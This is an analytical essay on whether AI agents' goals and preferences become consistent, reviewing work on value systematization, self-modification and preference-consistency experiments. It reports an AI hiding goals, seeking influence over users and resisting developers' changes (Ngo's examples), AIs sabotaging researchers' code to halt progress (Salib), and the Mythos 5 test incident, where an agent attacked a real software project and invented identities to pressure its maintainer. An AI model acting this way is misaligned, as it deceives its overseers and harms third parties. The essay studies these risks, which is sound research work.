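The fifth premise is false as stated, because several processes put agents with inconsistent goals at a disadvantage. But most of these processes give less frequent or less specific feedback than the ones that correct beliefs.

| Feedback | How often it arrives | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss in pretraining | At every token | The prediction that was off |
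| A failed prediction during a task | Whenever the agent checks a result | A false belief, if the agent can trace the cause |
| A money pump | Only when someone exploits a cycle | A loss, but not which preference to change |
| Wasted work | Often, on long tasks | A delay, which memory loss can also cause |
| Reward for finishing a long task | Often only at the end | Whether the whole run succeeded |
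| Checks against a written specification | As often as trainers make them | The answer that broke a rule |
| Competition | When developers or customers choose a system | Which system performs better overall |

When two of a model's estimates disagree about how often a machine fails, a long enough record of failures will show which estimate is further off. But when an agent loses money to a dealer because its preferences form a cycle, reversing any one of them removes the cycle, as with the scheduler that could not rank its three patients, and stops the losses. The losses therefore give the agent a reason to become consistent but no reason to choose one ranking over another. Checks against a specification do favour a particular ranking, but only because people chose it when they wrote the rules.

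## How reflection and self-modification could consolidate goals

On the rival view, a capable agent will come to rank its goals by thinking about what it wants. It notices that two of its goals conflict, has some preference about how to resolve the conflict, adopts a rule, and builds the rule into itself or a successor.

Suppose an AI hospital scheduler sometimes puts the most urgent patients first and sometimes those who have waited longest. It notices that it has swapped the same two patients back and forth all morning. Because it gives more weight to preventing deaths than to avoiding complaints, it decides to rank patients by urgency and use waiting time only to break ties. It then saves this rule in its standing instructions, or trains its replacement on decisions that follow it. A scheduler that gave more weight to avoiding complaints would have put waiting time first, and its goals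 would have become just as consistent.

### From conflicting drives to one goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement leads systems towards a single design based on von Neumann's work in economics. In 2008 he argued that such systems will turn their goals into utility functions, starting from the claim that any system that pursues goals has reason to model how it works and to improve itself. He expected these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced design unless developers counteract them.

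An agent can leave its aims vague while it handles one request at a time. This becomes harder when it designs a successor or divides its computing power among several projects, because it then has to decide how much each aim is worth.

The first capable AIs may have no clear goal. They could have a mix of conflicting habits and drives, and what they end up pursuing could depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Suppose an AI wants to produce water, then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form called deuterium. Part of the AI counts only heavy water as water, and part counts only ordinary water. If each part keeps undoing the other's work, the AI wastes its resources. It could stop the waste by making only heavy water, or by putting 90 percent of its resources into heavy water and 10 percent into ordinary water. An observer might be unable to tell whether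 the AI had changed its goal or worked out what the goal had meant all along. By the time the AI had resolved most conflicts of this kind, it might also be capable enough to stop its developers from changing the resulting goals.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the end of an AI's reflection and self-modification "reflective equilibrium", a state in which its core preferences no longer change, or hardly do. They expect each revision to follow from preferences the AI already has, as it does in people. An AI that has a drive like curiosity but no fondness for it could replace the drive with an explicit calculation of what new information is worth. This would make its goals tidier but remove a trait that people value.

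In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a conflict between whatever leads a chatbot to encourage a user's psychosis and whatever leads it to make things up. An AI reflecting on this conflict could settle it only by drawing on its other drives, which might be just as strange. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but see no reason to think that all minds do.

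### Systematizing beliefs and values

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more detailed account of how values might become consistent. He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He uses "values" to mean whatever the agent considers desirable for its own sake.

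Ngo starts with beliefs, which can change in the same way. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to explain most animal behaviour by natural selection. In both cases, one broad theory absorbed many narrower beliefs. Scientists prefer simple theories, but a theory also has to fit the data. The simplicity of Newton's theory could not make up for its slightly wrong prediction of Mercury's orbit.

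When an agent simplifies its values, simplicity competes with its wish to keep the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. The same drive to simplify acts on beliefs, but only beliefs must also fit data. An agent that cares enough about simplicity can drop an inconvenient value, whereas an astronomer can't ignore Mercury's orbit to get a simpler theory. After each revision, the agent wants to keep its revised values, so a series of small changes could leave it with values very different from its original ones.

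Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. This gives them clear answers where other people's intuitions conflict, but commits them to conclusions that many people reject. One commenter thought utilitarianism had given up far too much for simplicity, and compared it to a very simple theory of physics that makes absurd predictions. Physicists could refute such a theory by testing its predictions, whereas critics of utilitarianism have to appeal mostly to intuitions that utilitarians have already decided to override.

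People don't systematize everything. For instance, they rarely try to derive their taste in food from a principle. Ngo suspects that AIs will systematize their values less than people do, because large neural networks have more room to store separate values and less need to compress them. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI would end up wanting only something tiny and absurd, such as a particular shape of molecule. Earlier versions of the AI would see that goal as alien and resist it.

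He suggests that training could either simplify an AI's values or preserve the ones it has. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency so that skills carry over to new tasks. If trainers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain. But gradient descent changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve existing values. A model could also reason about how to reconcile its values, and later training could build its conclusions into the weights.

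In one of Ngo's examples, an AI has learned to value both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy. Suppose a lonely user tells it that he wants to spend less time chatting and more time with his friends. The first value favours keeping him talking, and the second favours encouraging him to go. The AI notices that both connection and apparent trustworthiness usually give it influence over people. If it adopts "gaining influence over humans" as its value, it can rank the two replies by how much influence each would bring. It might still encourage him to go, but only because a grateful user is easier to influence later. Its developers might see no change in its behaviour until it found a faster way to gain influence.

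In another of his examples, an AI combines obedience and human morality into the single goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Both AIs have become more consistent, but only the second has a goal close to what most developers would want. Ngo calls the whole account speculative and says this process would be hard to predict or detect.

### Narrower values

Values can also become simpler by becoming narrower, a process Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources in general. If the network can represent money more simply than resources, the broader value may disappear.

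The two processes can work together. If an agent systematizes nine of its ten values into one, the tenth may look needlessly complicated beside it, and the agent could simplify its values further by dropping the tenth. Concretization could also help developers. An AI might behave well only to get a chance to pursue a hidden goal later. If that goal rarely affects what the AI does, further training could remove it and leave the good behaviour.

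A recent experiment found something closer to concretization than to systematization. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. Each agent read a short statement of values at the start of every session. One statement encouraged openness to new approaches, and another encouraged conserving what already worked. In the main experiments the statements stayed fixed, and agents given the openness statement produced better programs overall than agents given the conservation statement.

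On one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, the researchers also let the agents revise their statements in every session. The spread in scores between agents that started with different values shrank to about a third. Agents that started with openness did worse than when their values were fixed, and those that started with conservation did better. But in a preliminary analysis, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task and several times their original length.

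This is to be expected when agents revise their values while working on a single problem, since a value that covers only that problem has no disadvantage for them. The threefold figure measures how well the agents' programs performed, so it doesn't show that their values converged. The statements were also instructions in a file, which an agent can rewrite without changing anything it learned in training.

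### Why repair a conflict at all?

A commenter asked Ngo why an agent with conflicting values needs to do anything about them, when it could act on whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. This policy is consistent if each value always counts for the same amount. But the strength of an impulse often depends on the options being compared, so the policy lets an agent make decisions but doesn't reliably keep them consistent. The car buyer followed it and ended up with a cycle.

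Another commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value some simpler W instead. It might use W as a quick guide for making plans, but it would keep checking the plans against X, Y and Z. To replace those values with W, it would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh them. Taken far enough, such a desire would leave it with no values at all, because having none is the simplest option.

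Ngo replied that the values X, Y and Z are often too vague to check against. Someone who believes in not lying may have no settled view on what counts as a lie. Someone else may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, and wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five, yet also think that using a lever makes no moral difference. An agent that wants clear answers in a wide range of cases will have to change some of its values. This is a good reply for such an agent, but it gives an agent much less reason to change a precise value that conflicts with none of its others.

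An agent can also settle a conflict by adding an exception, such as "in this kind of case, honesty gives way to kindness". One commenter compared this to chess, where players' rules gain detail and exceptions as the players improve. Enough exceptions might make an agent's choices consistent in every case it meets, but its values would become more complicated. Consistency therefore doesn't require the broad, simple goals that worry Ngo.

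An agent may not need to become coherent to become capable. People become more capable by earning money, studying and making powerful friends, but they are more likely to sort out what they want by reflecting, for instance on a long walk. These activities compete for time, and some people spend much of their lives looking for inner harmony and achieve little else. An AI with limited computing power faces a similar choice between studying the world and studying itself. It also acquires most of its habits before it can reflect on them, so they may be as hard to untangle as people's habits are.

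The usual reply is that difficult tasks require coherence of any mind. But this requirement, like a reward for finishing a long task, affects only aims that come into play in the same project. Reflection can reconcile aims from different projects only if the agent remembers both projects or the developers train it on its conclusions.

### Where reflection stops

Even an agent determined to resolve conflicts among its values could do so badly. Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) considers someone who values both individual freedom and the preservation of human cultures. Balancing the two values is hard because some cultures restrict their members, and dropping one value is much easier. Someone who drops a value is unlikely to regain it, because their remaining values give them no reason to.

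Armstrong traces the problem to how reflection ends. It stops when an agent's values no longer give it a reason to change them, regardless of the values it started with, so any mistake that produces a stable set of values will last. Discussing the post, he and a commenter considered requiring values to stay about as complex as they were at the start. This would stop an agent from dropping half of what it cares about, but the agent could still replace a value with a worse one that is equally complex.

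The goals an AI ends up with can also depend on the order in which it reviews its judgments. For example, the scheduler might review its three conflicting judgments about patients A, B and C one at a time, keeping each one that fits with those it has already accepted.

| Judgments reviewed first | Judgment dropped | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| A before B, B before C | C before A | A, B, C |
| B before C, C before A | A before B | B, C, A |
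| C before A, A before B | B before C | C, A, B |

All three final orders are consistent, and the scheduler would have no reason to leave whichever one it reached. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people they know who trace their outlook on life to a single thought they had at about age six. Those people doubt that the same thought would have come to them later, or that it would have mattered as much. An agent that kept a record of its original judgments, reviewed them in several different sequences and compared the results would depend less on chance, but it would still need a reason to prefer one result.

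Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested whether models stop revising themselves when nobody tells them what to aim for. Six models each started with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model wrote a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted the change or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

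| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Share of drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop. In one round the model called its revision a "remarkable evolution", though it had changed little more than headings and adjectives, such as "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". General capability doesn't explain the differences between models well, because Gemini-3 Pro came out at about the same time as the two Claude models but rarely stopped. The task also mattered for some models. GPT-5.1 finished all three runs that had no assigned goal, but none of the runs about happiness.

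All six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even after many revisions. This may be due more to their training than to reflection, because each model wrote every version of a prompt with the same weights. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, and a model might behave differently from its prompt. Models declared themselves finished by their own standards, so the result shows that some models reach a stopping point, but not whether it is a good one.

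In one conversation from the experiment, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" too often. The copy testing it replied that the word didn't appear in the prompt at all, and the first copy admitted that it had made this up. The prompt's text was enough to settle this factual question, but it couldn't have settled the value judgment of whether a prompt with less emphasis on avoiding sycophancy would be better.

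### When reflection unsettles goals

Agents built on language models may have a practical reason to examine their goals. An agent working on a long task has to check what each subgoal is for, or it may spend hours on something the user doesn't need. The same habit could lead it to examine why it follows the user's instructions at all. It might also consider what its values would imply in situations unlike any in its training, such as having far more power, and reach conclusions that its trainers never tested. Once it recognizes that its goals compete for time and resources, it has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking from later changes.

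Training penalizes an agent for abandoning its task but rewards it for working out what the task is for. Thinking about a goal also doesn't always let an agent change it. People can ask whether they want to feel thirsty, but they stay thirsty whatever they decide. But some hunger strikers refuse food for a cause they reasoned their way to, so a considered goal can sometimes override a deeper drive without removing it.

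In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether the models of the time were moving in this direction. They describe an agent's plan as a stack, with broad aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. A good planner reconsiders part of the stack when doing so would change what it does next. But if the agent would give up a broad aim on reconsidering it, better planning could lead it to abandon that aim.

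In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tried to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and had to switch to the quadratic formula when factoring failed. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should change their approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. GPT-4's decisions to switch therefore matched its own considered judgment more closely than GPT-3.5-turbo's did.

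In another test, researchers asked each model which of two cards it would rather have in the card game Dominion, for every pair in a set of six. GPT-4's preferences contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, however they worded the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

Lucassen and colleagues infer that more capable models may be more likely to give up their alignment if it is unstable and the models examine it. They call the results very preliminary, and their test, which used preferences between Dominion cards, supports a narrower conclusion. Players want cards that help them win, so a preference between two cards is largely a belief about which one is more useful, and the rules of the game could show that belief to be wrong. GPT-4's answers are evidence that a stronger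 model repairs inconsistencies when someone points them out, but they are little evidence about conflicts between goals a model pursues for their own sake.

### Whether an AI would risk changing itself

An agent that cares about its goals might refuse to modify itself in case it ended up with different ones. The legal scholar Peter Salib makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He imagines that developers reward an AI for making paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal instead. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It is better at earning the reward, but its different goal makes it a dangerous rival to the AI that built it.

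The AI couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it may not understand. Making exact copies of itself would avoid retraining, but if it wants to be the one bending as much metal as possible, each copy will want that too and they will compete for the metal. Faster hardware would be safer, though Salib thinks even that could change what the AI wants.

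Salib therefore expects an AI to hold back from building a successor until it can give that successor the goals it wants. Recognizing the danger seems easier than building a better AI, which in turn seems easier than building one with the right goals. If AIs acquire these abilities in that order, they will see the risk before they can remove it. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it. He accepts that people could push ahead anyway, but suggests that AIs might coordinate to stop them, for example by putting bugs in researchers' code.

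Salib's argument makes the last step of the rival view less certain, since an AI might never build its new rule into a more capable successor. But it could adopt the rule and save it in its instructions, which is much less risky than retraining. The models in the experiments by Stroganov and Liang and colleagues revised their instructions when invited to. Their weights didn't change, so the experiments hardly test whether an AI would refuse a deeper change.

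The argument also assumes that the AI knows which goals to protect. An AI with conflicting goals would first have to decide which of them its successor should have, so concern about its successor's goals could give it another reason to resolve the conflict. But if it learned to pass on its goals perfectly before doing so, the successor would inherit the conflict.

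## How consistent the preferences and behaviour of language models are

If money pumps, wasted work and reflection make goals more consistent, stronger language models should have more consistent preferences than weaker ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that they did in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Ajavi and colleagues used a harder test in 2026 and found no clear trend.

### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

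Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a utility function that would account for the answers.

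A model doesn't always choose the same way, so they gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's average is 1 point above y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

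A utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Cycles in the models' preferences also became rarer with size. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent formed one. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or put them after long extracts of code.

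Larger models also came closer to ranking gambles by expected utility, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances. A model can pass this test only if its beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

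The utilities of different models grew more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Training can therefore draw models towards similar preferences even though no fact about the world makes those preferences correct. The models did not converge on what developers wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

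One result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that models become less consistent with scale. Larger models' discounting of delayed money fitted a hyperbolic curve better. On this curve, a sum due in t months is worth the sum divided by (1 + kt) today. With k = 1, $1,500 in a month is worth $750 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today instead. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,000 is worth about $77 and the $1,500 about $107, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,500. When the year is up, it takes the $1,000 after all. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, but an agent that followed this curve on a long project would keep abandoning its plans.

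Some models chose the same letter even when the order of the options was swapped. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the unchanging letter as indifference and counted such cases as an even split, which made the utility functions fit much better. But GPT-4o may have had a preferential gap instead. Offering it a choice between $3,100 and the car would help distinguish the two.

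### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajavi and colleagues tested how models' choices change when one option gets slightly better or worse. They took outcomes from the 2025 list and made each into a seven-step ladder, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. Each ladder varies only one feature, such as how well made a generator is. Models compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times for each pair.

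For each ladder and each outside outcome, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the steps improve. If a model chooses the fourth step over some outside outcome 10 times out of 20, but the fifth step only 9 times, it fails. The table gives the share of cases in which a model passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
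| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 models of every size more consistent, especially the smallest, but it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent. Size had no clear effect, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with it.

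The models could tell which steps were better. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.4 percent of the time. Yet when it compared each step separately with the same outcome from outside the ladder, it sometimes chose the worse step more often than it chose the better one.

A high score can also come from choices that hardly depend on the steps. If a model rejects all seven steps, its win rate is zero at each one and so never falls from one step to the next. Rejecting them all may be reasonable, because even a very good generator need not outrank a fall in global poverty. But such cases provide little evidence about whether the model's preferences are finely ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average win rates were notably flat. With reasoning on, a statistical test found a clear trend across the steps in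 only 58.0 percent of its cases, the lowest figure for any model. The figure was 86.1 percent for GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning, which did worst in the table. Reasoning lowered this figure at every size of GPT-5.4, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from firmer choices that leave fewer close calls.

The low scores on religion and personal freedom are less certain than they look, because only four of the 100 ladders covered those topics, and only one of the four was about religion.

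### Why the two studies disagree

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easier than finding one that still fits when the options change. Mazeika and colleagues tested their functions on choices held out from the fitting, but those choices involved the same 500 outcomes. Ajavi and colleagues changed the outcomes.

Their models also look fairly consistent by a looser standard. Ajavi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80 percent of the pairs and used it to predict the rest from the step number and the outside outcome. When one trial in which the model chose the step was compared with one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability of choosing the step 91.8 percent of the time on average. When they shuffled the step numbers, this fell to 66.4 percent. So the models responded to improvements in the right direction, but not reliably enough to keep all seven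 steps in order.

Because the test requires all six moves from one step to the next to hold, even a low reversal rate reduces the score considerably. If each move had an independent 5 percent chance of a reversal, all six would hold in about 74 percent of cases (0.95⁶), which is roughly the score of GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning. A reversal rate of about 8.5 percent per move would be enough to produce the score of the larger GPT-5.4. Cycles and reversals are also most likely between options close in value, and neighbouring steps are much closer in value than a kayak and an asteroid strike.

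The range of models also matters, because Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, some of which may barely have understood the questions. Preferences could become much more consistent as models improve to the level of a competent chatbot and then stop becoming more consistent, which would fit both sets of results. The ladder test is better evidence about whether a model's preferences will carry over to new options, but its pass-or-fail score makes the models look less consistent than they are.

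### Judging coherence by eye

Both studies depend on answers to a questionnaire, and a model may behave differently when it has a task to do. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory of behaviour, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test it, he asked volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 well-known people, animals and other organisms, institutions and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others by how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. None of the volunteers knew his hypothesis.

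Within each group, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. But the volunteers often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He suggested that people may simply find it harder to follow a cleverer creature's plans. A sea anemone does so few things that a single goal can account for them all, but that doesn't make it better at pursuing goals than a crow.

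The choice of institutions could also have produced the pattern. An institution can become well known because its people are clever or because they work well together. So well-known institutions without unusually clever people will tend to be well coordinated, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general.

Even if the theory is right, an agent could become less coherent and still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a consistent aim. An agent with a capability of 10 and 80 percent of it serving a consistent aim has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 30 and half of it serving such an aim has an effectiveness of 15.

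### Bias and variance in models' errors

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, to replace these judgments with measurements. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. If the right answer is B and the model always answers C, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered among A, C and D, much of the error is variance. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

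variance / (bias² + variance).

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03, and a larger model has 0.01 of each. Total error falls from 0.12 to 0.02, but error incoherence rises from 25 to 50 percent because squared bias falls by a larger factor than variance does.

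Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent, meaning that a larger share of the error came from variance, on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. To see whether this was only because those questions were harder, they also compared answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

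The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. General knowledge questions were grouped by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Performance improved with model size in every group, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose slightly on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at much the same rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

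They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was like a long valley, curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. After training, each model had to descend from new starting points, using its own previous steps. Larger models got closer to the bottom. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

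This is weaker evidence about goals than it sounds, because every training example moved towards the correct point, which left the models no other goal to learn. A small model that misses that point in the same way each time probably can't calculate the steps well enough, and nothing suggests that it has a different goal.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. Bias can come from a model's failure to do what training rewarded, or from a difference between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but not the second. If so, the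 errors of a very capable model with a badly chosen reward would be mostly bias.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.01 to 0.0025 and error incoherence from 50 to 20 percent. An agent can't average actions such as deleting a file or sending an email, but it can often check a plan several times before it acts.

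### What error incoherence leaves out

Critics objected that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error incoherence of zero, while a model that almost never fails could have an error incoherence close to 1 if its few errors were scattered. Randomness can also be the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat.

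The measure also can't detect the inconsistency that Ajavi and colleagues found. The car buyer whose preferences form a cycle could make each choice the same way every time, so his choices would have no variance. The revised version of Hägele and colleagues' paper uses the term "error-incoherence", which makes this limitation clearer.

Another criticism is that longer reasoning may not cause the variance in answers. Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more scattered guesses, so comparing different questions can't establish that length is the cause. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but critics pointed out that on some questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one option, while longer arguments can reach several. Anyone's longer answers to those questions would be more varied for that reason.

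When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is further evidence that longer reasoning on a particular attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the reason its answers vary.

Critics also thought the paper overemphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, because error incoherence stayed level or fell with size in many of the comparisons. Hägele and colleagues, in their summary, call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the effect of length their most robust finding. Their models date from summer 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. But greater reliability wouldn't by itself refute that finding, which concerns the make-up of the errors, not their number.

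### An attack that a model judged harmful

A more recent case shows a capable agent acting against its own stated judgment. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns a cybersecurity test run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack didn't succeed.

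In October 2026 AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The model often agreed that it would be harmful when asked, but still attacked when left to carry on. The attack rate didn't fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

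Random variation explains little of this. Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed the episode from a fixed point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. If an attack counts as 1 and restraint as 0, Mythos 5 has a squared bias of 0.83², or about 0.69, and a variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so its error incoherence is 17 percent. A model that attacked in 13 percent of replays would have an error incoherence of 87 percent, although it would be much safer. For a single yes-or-no case scored this way, error incoherence is always 1 minus the failure rate, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

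Mythos 5 acted consistently, but its actions conflicted with its judgment of them. One explanation is that it falsely believed the target was simulated. It often concluded this in its reasoning, despite evidence that the target was real. But The Indian Express reports that it never mistook a simulated target for a real one, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some errors in each direction. AISI calls this one-sided pattern motivated reasoning, because the errors favoured conclusions that let the model continue with its task.

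Another explanation is that the model prioritized finishing the task over avoiding harm. In a review of related incidents, Anthropic distinguished "biased reasoning", in which its models misread evidence that they were on the real internet, from "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to complete a task. The same attack can result from either biased reasoning, which is a fault in beliefs, or recklessness, which is a fault in goals.

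The case also shows how a false belief can go uncorrected. Exercises like this one normally have simulated targets, so a model that assumed its targets were simulated would usually have been right, and might have scored better than one that stopped to check. The assumption caused harm only when the target was real, and then it mostly harmed someone other than the model.

### Beliefs, goals or noise

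A model's choices can be inconsistent because its beliefs change with the wording, because its goals do, or because of noise. Suppose a model that advises doctors usually recommends a treatment when a patient's record comes as a table, but not when the same record comes as a letter. The treatment helps people who have the disease and harms those who don't, so the model should recommend it once the probability of disease passes some threshold. That threshold depends on how much weight the model gives to each kind of mistake.

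Researchers could separately measure the probability a model assigns to a disease and the threshold probability at which it recommends treatment. To find the threshold, they would tell the model the probability that the patient has the disease, raise it in small steps and note where the model starts to recommend treatment. To find the probability the model itself assigns, they could offer it a choice between a prize if the patient turns out to have the disease and the same prize with a stated chance q. The value of q at which the model switches is its degree of belief that the patient has the disease. This works with any prize that the model prefers to no prize. Repeating every question would measure how much the model's answers vary by chance.

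| Cause of the inconsistency | Probability of disease (table, letter) | Threshold (table, letter) | Repeated recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable belief | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | Mostly treat for the table, mostly not for the letter |
| Unstable goal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | Mostly treat for the table, mostly not for the letter |
| Noise | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Split about evenly for both |

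The recommendations alone don't show whether a belief or a goal is unstable, because the pattern is the same in both rows. Existing studies each include part of the design. Ajavi and colleagues repeated every choice, which rules out most of the noise. Mazeika and colleagues used some gambles with stated odds and others in which the model had to estimate them. If a model ranked gambles consistently only when it knew the odds, the inconsistency would probably come from its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one degree of belief could predict a model's decisions, and some of their prompts stated the penalty for each mistake.

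Preferences between outcomes are harder to separate from beliefs, because a short description leaves most of the consequences open. A model that ranks a 10 percent fall in poverty below some other outcome may place little value on reducing poverty, or it may expect the fall to be brief. Similarly, a reversal between two steps on a ladder could come from the model's beliefs about what each step would lead to rather than from its preferences. Researchers could describe more of the consequences and check whether the reversals disappear, though no description can cover them all.

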